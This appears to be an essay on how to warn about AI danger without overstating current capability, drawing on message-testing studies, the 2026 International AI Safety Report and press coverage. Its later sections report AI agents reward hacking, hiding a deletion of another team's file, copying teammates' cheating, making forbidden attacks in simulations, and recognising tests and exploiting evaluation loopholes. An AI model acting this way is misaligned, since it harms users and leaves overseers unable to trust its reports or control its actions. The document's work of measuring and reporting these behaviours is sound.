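An extinction warning depends on how likely AI is to become powerful enough to kill everyone and how likely it would then be to do so. One researcher put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 25%. A sceptic might accept the 40% but put the second chance at 1%. Suppose the results of 2026 persuade both to raise the 40% to 60%.

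| | Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Extinction risk before | Extinction risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Both estimates rise by half, but the researcher's is still 25 times the sceptic's. The sceptic can accept all the results and still think that the researcher exaggerates the danger, though it has become harder to argue that the researcher exaggerates what AI can do. A proof about 3-SAT doesn't show whether a more capable AI would turn against people, or whether they could stop it.

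METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also treats capability and risk as separate questions. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

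## Warning of AI danger without overstating what AI can do now

Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still want to describe today's systems accurately. Research on how to word warnings is little help to such a person, because it measures how alarmed people become or how willing they are to act, but not how capable they come to think AI is.

### Which messages alarm people or move them to act

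*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Each person answered 15 questions that showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so people saw each message a little over three times on average.

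Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The survey didn't test these explanations. It also only ranked the four messages against each other, so someone who found all four persuasive still had to call one the worst. The researchers came from organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, though this gave them no obvious reason to make the extinction message do badly.

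A campaigner who switches from warning about extinction to warning about job losses will not necessarily exaggerate less. A warning that AI is about to take people's jobs implies that it can do the work now or will be able to soon, while an extinction warning usually concerns systems that nobody has built.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk), Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three randomly chosen groups each read a different article about how future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

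The frightening article increased perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. The hopeful article's small lead seems to have come partly from readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation would be effective. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the experiment tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

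Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a more dramatic result, but from a weaker test. A hundred Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. The study had no control group, and participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed. They could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". Twenty of the hundred were Wilson's friends and relatives.

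None of these studies asked people, after they had read the messages, what they thought AI could do. Johanna's articles all told readers that AI was advancing rapidly, so it would have been natural to ask how far they thought it had got. Without that question, a message could score highest in any of these tests by making people overestimate what AI can do now.

### Five practices

The mistakes in earlier warnings suggest some ways to avoid overstating AI's capability:

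- Make clear whether the capability exists now or is a forecast.
- Give a date and a probability for any forecast.
- Name the model and describe the conditions of the test.
- Report failures beside successes.
- Separate what a system can do from what it tends to do.

Colonel Hamilton broke the first of these rules when he described a thought experiment about a drone as a simulation. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons had a date but no probability, so nobody can score it properly. A speaker who gives a probability for a harm must think the capability behind it is at least that likely. For products already on sale, Raji and colleagues recommend first establishing whether they work at all.

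In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human terms made little difference to how people saw it. This result gives little support to a rule against such language, which critics might want to add, though there may be other reasons for one.

A warning that follows all five practices may still impress investors, but unlike most advertisements, it gives them the information they need to check it.

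### How the 2026 International AI Safety Report words its warnings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025 on AI's capabilities and risks. More than 100 experts gave guidance on the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the danger that AI might escape human control. They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but add that these systems are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. This warns readers about where AI is heading without making the systems of 2025 sound more dangerous than they were.

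Its forecasts usually have dates and sometimes probabilities. AI could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. If the trend continued, the length after m months would be

30 minutes × 2^(m/7)

After 49 months, in about January 2030, that gives 64 hours, or eight working days. Bengio and colleagues accordingly forecast tasks of several days by 2030. They add that 80% reliability is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks are tidier than real work.

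They also report a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. Specialists in AI forecasting put the probability at 20%, and generalists with excellent forecasting records put it at 8%.

But the report also presents four scenarios for 2030, ranging from progress stalling to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work. It calls all of them plausible without giving any a probability, so readers can pick the one that suits how worried they want to be.

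The report is less consistent about naming models and tests. Its executive summary mentions an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, but doesn't name the agent or the competition. Someone who reads only the summary cannot look up the result or tell how hard the task was.

Bengio and colleagues report AI's failures very well. They list things AI cannot do, such as useful housework, directly below a list of things it can do. They describe agents that win medals in mathematics competitions and agents that abandon a task because an advertisement pops up. They cite studies in which AI made programmers 20–30% faster, and another in which it slowed experienced programmers by 19% even though the programmers thought it was helping.

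The summary separates capability from propensity less clearly. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Recognising a test is a capability, but exploiting a loophole also depends on what a model tends to do when it finds one. Readers can't tell whether the models have become more capable, more prone to misbehave, or both.

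### Three ways to describe Gray Swan's results

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that are easy to describe badly. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy whatever measures success instead of doing the job properly. The test gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on "ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios.

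Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which someone asks an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
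| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An overstated warning based on these figures might read, "AI has become so clever that it cheats on almost two thirds of the tasks people give it." This generalizes from the worst of 20 models to all AI, and from Gray Swan's scenarios to everything people use AI for. It also treats cheating as a sign of intelligence.

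GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate below 1% in this test, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is almost as new, cheated in nearly a fifth of its runs. Saying that the latest AI agents have practically stopped cheating would therefore understate the problem.

An accurate version has to be longer: "In tests published in December 2026, Gray Swan found that AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks in between 0.8% of runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), averaged over 25 scenarios. These rates measure how the models behaved in the tests, not how capable they are."

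The cheating rates are a misleading guide to which model is most powerful. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, but it belongs to an older generation than the Gemini 4 models, all of which cheated much less. Claude Opus 5 also cheated more than its successor, Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it is extremely good at breaking into computer systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that it succeeded in every attempt on the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built.

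The rates are also uncertain. Faisal puts the rate for Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be partly luck, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained by luck. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which is worth mentioning when citing its rankings.

A low rate in this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. So a company that runs agents in teams can't rely on a rate measured under other conditions.

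AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, made forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. Newer models are evidently not better behaved in every respect, even if they cheat less on ordinary tasks.

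### Does careful wording survive the headlines?

Critics of this advice can object that few people will ever see the careful version, because most people read only the headline.

People who want to warn of AI danger without overstating what AI can do now have plenty of examples to draw on. In July 2026 AISI reported on cheating by AI models in security tests. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule, stated that it had not told the models to cheat, and presented its results as lower-bound estimates. Constantin (2026) reported the news under the headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, which was accurate but would have been just as accurate if each model had cheated once in a thousand attempts. The subheading at least specified that there were five models and that the tasks concerned computer security.

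AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. EconoTimes left this out of its headline. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called existing safety practices "insufficient", whereas Bengio and colleagues had written that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations.

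Press releases, like journalists, can overstate what AI can do. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the safety report, AI could now complete some software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours". In the report itself, the best systems completed tasks of just over two hours only half the time, and were reliable only on tasks of up to about half an hour. The press release did include the report's point that AI still fails at some simple tasks.

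One reply is that people who issue warnings can write the short version themselves and include the most important condition. AISI put the words "in simulations" in the title of its work on supply-chain attacks, so a journalist who copied the title would also copy the condition.

Numbers also seem to be reported more accurately than adjectives. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article, includes Gray Swan's figures of 0.8% and 62.8% and the number of scenarios, 25. But Gray Swan's "ordinary tasks" appear there as "complex tasks", which makes the agents sound more impressive. The same change appears in the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), and Cawley asks in the subheading whether this is "the end of reward hacking".

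Summaries can also misstate numbers. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the figure is a share of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, so 0.8% of them would be a fifth of one. Readers can spot this mistake because Gray Swan explained how it calculated the rates, and they can correct the safety report's press release because the report gives success rates. If the originals had been vague, nobody could have shown that the short versions were wrong.

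This reply is only partly convincing, since far more people see a headline than check it. But it gives speakers a reason to be careful, because an exaggerated statement would probably produce headlines at least as bad and much harder to correct.

### Does caution leave people unprepared?

A more serious objection is that dwelling on what AI can't do yet may leave people unprepared for when it can. In February, the safety report by Bengio and colleagues listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By October, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The report also forecast that AI would handle software tasks of several hours by 2027, but METR found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A government that had based its plans for the next few years on the report's list of limits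 would have been unprepared within months.

Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical use. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

Exaggerating today's AI would not solve this dilemma. If someone warns that AI can already do original mathematics, and a listener tries it and finds that it can't, the listener has less reason to believe the next warning. Johanna's experiment offers a little support for this. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear on how they saw the risk. But she did not test whether exaggeration caused the loss of credibility.

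Exaggeration can also make people prepare for the wrong thing, as Senator Merkley's worry about emotion recognition might have done.

People can prepare for a capability without believing that it exists. A town can justify building a flood wall by showing that a flood is likely enough, without claiming that one has started. Similarly, someone warning about AI could say that no current system can do some dangerous task, that there is a 20% chance one will be able to within two years, and that the necessary precautions take three years to put in place. That is a strong argument for starting now, provided the 20% is an honest estimate.

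The statement about current systems also needs a date, because it may soon be false. Anyone who repeats it should first check that it is still true, which in 2026 could mean checking every few months.
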